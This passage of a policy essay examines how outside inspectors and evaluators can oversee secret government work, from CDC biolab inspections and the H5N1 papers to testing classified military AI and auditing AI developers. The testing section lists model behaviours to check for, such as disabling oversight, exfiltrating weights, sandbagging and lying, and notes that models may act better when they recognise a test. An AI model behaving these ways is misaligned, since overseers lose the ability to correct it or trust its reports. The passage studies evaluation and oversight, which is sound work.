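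In August 2019 an Army spokeswoman told Myers that no employees had been exposed, but the CDC wrote in its report on its March inspection that the person without breathing protection had been exposed to a select agent in the air. The spokeswoman may have meant only the waste water failures, but without the report nobody outside could have asked about the discrepancy.

The list of select agents also limited the CDC's authority, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The new coronavirus was not on the list in early 2020, so the laboratory could work on it while its registration was still suspended.

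### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. They had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both projects and had not classified either. Under NSDD-189, the government could ask the journals to leave out details but had no general power to order it.

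The US government consulted on two H5N1 bird flu papers with the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts set up after the anthrax letters. The board can only advise, and its original mandate excluded research the government had classified from the start. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals waited, and flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments.

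In February 2012 a meeting of mostly flu specialists at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US panel met again in March to consider revised papers and new evidence. It voted unanimously to publish the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 to publish the Dutch one. The revised Dutch paper made clearer that the virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had thought. Officials had also found no practical way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

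One panel member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the second meeting to get the result they wanted. The complaint is hard to judge because the panel heard some of the evidence in private. But the members could read both papers in full and disagree openly about them, which outside experts could not have done with Clear Vision. Their main handicap was that the teams had finished the experiments before anyone asked the panel whether the results were too dangerous to publish.

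### The 2025 order and the new policy

Later policies required review before an experiment began. In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. A framework followed in 2017 (Reason, 2025). In May 2025 President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order that accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous work with too little oversight. It suspended federal funding for such research until officials wrote a new policy, due by early September.

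They took almost 11 months longer. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the result on 28 July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules applied to a limited list of germs, whereas the new policy applies to any research with sufficiently dangerous potential consequences. Research on a new virus could therefore be subject to review even if nobody had listed the virus, but the CDC's inspection powers still depend on the select agent list.

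The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might fall into that category, the scientist and a committee at the scientist's institution must assess the risks, and a single national body then advises the funding agency. That body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work raises no such concern. A scientist whose funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop it and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

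The policy covers scientists in the government's own laboratories and has no general exemption for military or classified work. An agency can ask for a review in 30 days instead of 90 if a project is critical to national security and its likely benefits exceed its risks. The policy is stricter than the arrangement for Bacchus, which the Pentagon alone reviewed. But the agencies that fund the research set up the "independent third-party" body, officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and the funding agency makes the final decision. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, but the report leaves out anything that might compromise national security, so readers may not be able to tell whether it covers any secret projects.

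The policy is also in tension with NSDD-189, a 1985 directive that forbids restrictions on unclassified basic research unless a statute provides for them. Under the policy, a scientist may have to accept limits on sharing unclassified results as a condition of funding. The policy cites a 2022 statute on biological research, so the government could argue that the exception applies.

The ban mostly does not cover research done only on computers, including the use of software to design new biological agents. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to make what was designed. A White House group will monitor AI's use in biology. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the funding suspension continues until they issue it and the review system is in place.

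### Why some outsiders could act

The CDC could stop work at Fort Detrick because a statute gave it that power, which the Army could not withdraw. Its inspectors already had clearances, so the Army could not delay a visit over missing clearances. They also checked things they could observe directly, such as whether the waste system worked and whether staff wore protection, so they did not need to know what the Army hoped to learn from its experiments.

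But the CDC had the same powers over Dugway, where they achieved little until a customer tested the product. The results differed partly because inspectors used those powers differently. A surprise visit and hours of video can reveal habits that staff would hide during a scheduled tour, and an independent test can reveal a fault missing from the paperwork. Outsiders could test Dugway's product only because the Army sent them samples.

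The legality of Clear Vision depended on how lawyers read the treaty and what the CIA intended. A sample from the project would not have settled the matter, and nobody outside the government had one. Most of the people who judged the project's legality worked for agencies with an interest in the answer. In 2001 the most effective outside check was a newspaper whose sources were willing to talk. The same conflict of interest weakened the self-regulation of nuclear weapons plants, and it could affect the NSA's use of a classified benchmark to judge AI models.

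The CDC's example suggests that a civilian inspector of military AI models would need a security clearance, a law that covers military systems, and the power to suspend their use. No civilian AI regulator in the United States has either of the last two.

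## How outside evaluators could work in classified facilities

An inspector with a clearance and legal authority would still have to do the work. A serious evaluator sends a model a great many questions and tasks, and tries a version without safeguards. The evaluator also reads internal records such as usage logs and incident reports, interviews staff, and publishes the result even if it is unwelcome. Classification affects each of these needs differently:

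| What the evaluator needs | What changes on a classified system |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model | Evaluators must work at a terminal in a secure room, with test software that the agency has approved |
| A version without safeguards | The military version may already refuse less, but the agency and the developer may both have to consent to the test |
| Internal records | The agency decides whether the evaluator has a need to know |
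| Staff interviews | Staff may discuss the work only with people cleared for it, in an approved room |
| Freedom to publish | Officials read the text first and may remove parts of it |

### Clearances, rooms and review

A Top Secret clearance typically took about eight months in early 2025. Developers often replace a model sooner, so if an agency started recruiting evaluators when a new model arrived, they might be ready only for the model's successor. The agency could avoid the delay by keeping a pool of people who already hold clearances, as the CDC does for its laboratory inspectors. But the United States generally gives clearances only to its own citizens, which rules out many AI researchers working there.

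Evaluators cannot bring their own phones or laptops into the secure room, and an official checks any software they bring in and any notes they take out. They may also lose their best tools, the AI models they now use to read through large amounts of data. On an isolated network, they could use only models the agency had already approved, which might include the one they came to test. But a secure room also allows some tests that are impossible elsewhere, such as trying the model on real intelligence reports, which no agency would send to a university.

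Publication is harder still. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign an agreement to submit anything they write on related subjects for government review before showing it to others. Under the standard form, the government agrees to respond within 30 working days, and the duty to submit work lasts for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book revealed any secrets. An evaluator who spent three months at an NSA site might therefore have to submit a later article about a commercial model if it touched on the same subject. Some independent researchers would turn down the work for that reason alone.

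### Tests that can happen outside

Evaluators could do part of the job without entering the building. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, advised American defence and intelligence agencies on what to test. They work at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them. They recommended checking whether a model tries to:

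- disable its oversight or copy its own weights elsewhere;
- underperform on purpose, sabotage a task or game its scores;
- use tools it has no permission to use, or pass on information without telling the user;
- lie about its actions and abilities.

They also recommended that testers attack the safeguards meant to contain such a model. This was advice, not an official requirement.

These tests don't require real military secrets. An evaluator could invent a crisis between two imaginary countries, write the intelligence reports for it, and give an unclassified copy of the model a reason to lie about them. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, suggest using synthetic scenarios of this kind, along with redacted documentation for each model. They identified only 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy among the almost 80,000 they screened, so evaluators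 have little experience to build on.

A model may behave better when it recognises that an invented scenario is a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may do this more often than the company believes. The military may also have retrained its copy, or connected it to tools that the outside copy lacks. Tests outside the facility can still find many faults, but a good result is only weak evidence about the system inside.

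### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times. None of that work involved classified information, so it gives some idea of how far secrecy hinders outside evaluation even under fairly good conditions.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that people did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

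The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a single case, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for each omission, but any organisation has more reason to withhold an embarrassing example than a flattering one. The public learned that the omitted examples were unfavourable only because METR was free to publish that finding.

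METR had much deeper access for a different project, which studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until late October, and held about fifteen interviews. Their work was equivalent to two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year of one person's work. A Top Secret clearance would take eight months, longer than the whole project. Executive Order 14409 gives government testers at most 30 days.

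METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

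The October reviewers saw one document and had nothing redacted, while those with eleven weeks of access had most of their best evidence redacted. This is probably because reviewers who see more secrets have more to leave out. Evaluators in a classified facility should expect a harsher tradeoff between what they can see and what they can publish, since officials can prosecute a leak and a company usually can't.

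METR's most useful right was to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A defence agency could grant evaluators the same right with little risk to security. A statement that secret evidence had lowered the evaluators' opinion of the monitoring could encourage an attacker, but it would not reveal where the weakness was.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which counts against the harshest version of this complaint. The point about authority is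 harder to answer, because a company that disliked a review could choose not to invite METR back.

### How much a small pool of reviewers costs

Classification also reduces the number of people who look. Suppose that each reviewer has a 20% chance of spotting a particular fault, and that one reviewer's success or failure has no connection with another's. The chance that at least one of them finds it is:

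- with 20 reviewers, 1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 98.8%
- with 3 reviewers, 1 − 0.8^3 = 48.8%

These figures are illustrative. Three reviewers would match the twenty only if each had about a 77% chance of finding the fault. Access to logs and staff should raise a reviewer's chances well above 20%, but 77% is a lot to expect for a subtle fault.

However, the calculation overstates the advantage of large groups, because real reviewers tend to miss the same things. They learned from the same papers and run the same tests. If they all work from the developer's report, as the October reviewers did, they all miss whatever it left out. They may use the same AI model to search the logs, know each other, or hear a colleague's verdict before reaching their own. In a large group, each may also assume someone else has checked the difficult part.

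To see how much this matters, suppose that the reviewers' shared methods can reveal only half of all faults. Each reviewer has a 40% chance of spotting a fault in that half and no chance of spotting any other, so the average is still 20%. The chance of finding a fault is now:

- with 20 reviewers, 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^20) ≈ 50%
- with 3 reviewers, 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^3) ≈ 39%

The extra 17 reviewers add 11 percentage points instead of 50. Adding just one person to the original three would add 10 points if that person used a different method and had a 20% chance of spotting the faults that the others cannot see, even if they found nothing else. An agency that can clear only a few people should therefore choose people who work differently from one another.

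The clearance system makes outside evaluation difficult because it favours people who have worked in government or for defence contractors. Foreign-born researchers and campaigners who distrust the agency are the least likely to get clearance, though they may be the ones with a different perspective.

### Ways to bring evaluators in

The quickest source of cleared evaluators is probably the federally funded research and development centres, which non-profits and universities run for government agencies. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that the Pentagon appoint some of them as outside assessors for the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and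 technical staff, and they do not rely on AI developers for money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost.

The centres would be independent of the developers, but not of the Pentagon, which funds them and includes the NSA. A centre that found fault with the NSA's judgement would be criticising part of its own sponsor. A civilian sponsor would reduce this conflict, and NIST already sponsors one such centre, for cybersecurity, though MITRE runs that one too. Agencies would also keep the final decision under the federation's plan, so the centres would improve the technical work but might not tell the public anything.

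Brundage and colleagues propose letting private auditors in and using four levels of assurance to grade how much anyone should rely on the result. The first level is the best current practice, and they suggest the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for the others.

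On a site with both commercial and ministry halls, an auditor could report a higher assurance level for the commercial ones, so readers would know how much of the verdict rested on trust. But the top two levels are not yet technically feasible, and auditors would need them most in a secret facility, where they depend on their host for the logs, the terminal and the escort. An AI summary might also omit important information. Since models change constantly, an audit can become misleading within weeks, so auditors would have to keep returning. An agency might be much less willing to agree to repeated visits than to a single one.

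Congress could avoid repeated negotiations over access by creating a permanent board for military AI, modelled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, that makes public recommendations. The best argument against the idea is that the nuclear board has lost its quorum and had requests refused. To prevent these problems, Congress could let members of the new board stay until their successors arrive, and let the board suspend a system if the agency withheld information. Congress has not given the nuclear board that power in 38 years, and the Pentagon would strongly resist it for anything used in combat. The evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could do some of the same work, if the final bill let them examine classified uses.

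Evaluators could write two reports, a complete classified one and a shorter public one. Commercial evaluations already come close to this. In early 2026, four developers joined a pilot assessment of how AI agents might go out of control inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement in which company boards, and sometimes regulators, receive the full text.

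If an evaluation produced a secret report and a public one, the agency that ran the system would usually decide what the public one could say. It could remove the worst findings and leave a report that was accurate but reassuring. Congress could limit this by specifying in advance what the public report must include, such as the verdict, the number of serious faults, and the evaluators' own statement on whether the secret report is worse. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators about the rest, but that is better than trusting the agency.

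Physical separation would help with the narrower problem of commercial data centres that an auditor can only partly check. If the ministry moved its 100 megawatts from the hypothetical site to its own building, an auditor could account for every chip that remained. The Army prefers isolated campuses, which would provide this separation. Separate halls with their own electricity meters would give the auditor much of the same benefit without a new building.

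Separation costs money because neither side can easily use the other's spare chips. If the ministry needed its computing only half the time, an average of 50 megawatts would sit idle, enough to run about 36,000 chips at the 1.4 kilowatts each assumed earlier. On a shared site, the owner could rent some of those chips out. Separation also doesn't improve oversight of the military models, and may weaken it by removing the last civilian staff who work near them. But it would protect the audit of the commercial developer, which is still worthwhile because far more people use the commercial models.

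### The White House Accord

The government has asked companies to bring in auditors but has not settled what those auditors may see. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding.

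The accord set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed on some in early December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

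A company could therefore comply by signing a contract as late as 31 December. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to work with external "auditors or evaluators". Anthropic may have little left to do, because it was already working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

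None of the dated commitments mentions defence work, so a company could meet every deadline even if its auditor looked only at its commercial models. The company would need the agreement of the agency concerned to open its classified work to an auditor. The officials who could arrange that are already on the task force that agreed the dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, who handled the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is one of its vice chairs.

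The accord also leaves out companies that run much of the military's computing. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Of the four suppliers on the Pentagon's main cloud contract, only Google has signed, so the accord does not commit Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle to hire an auditor.
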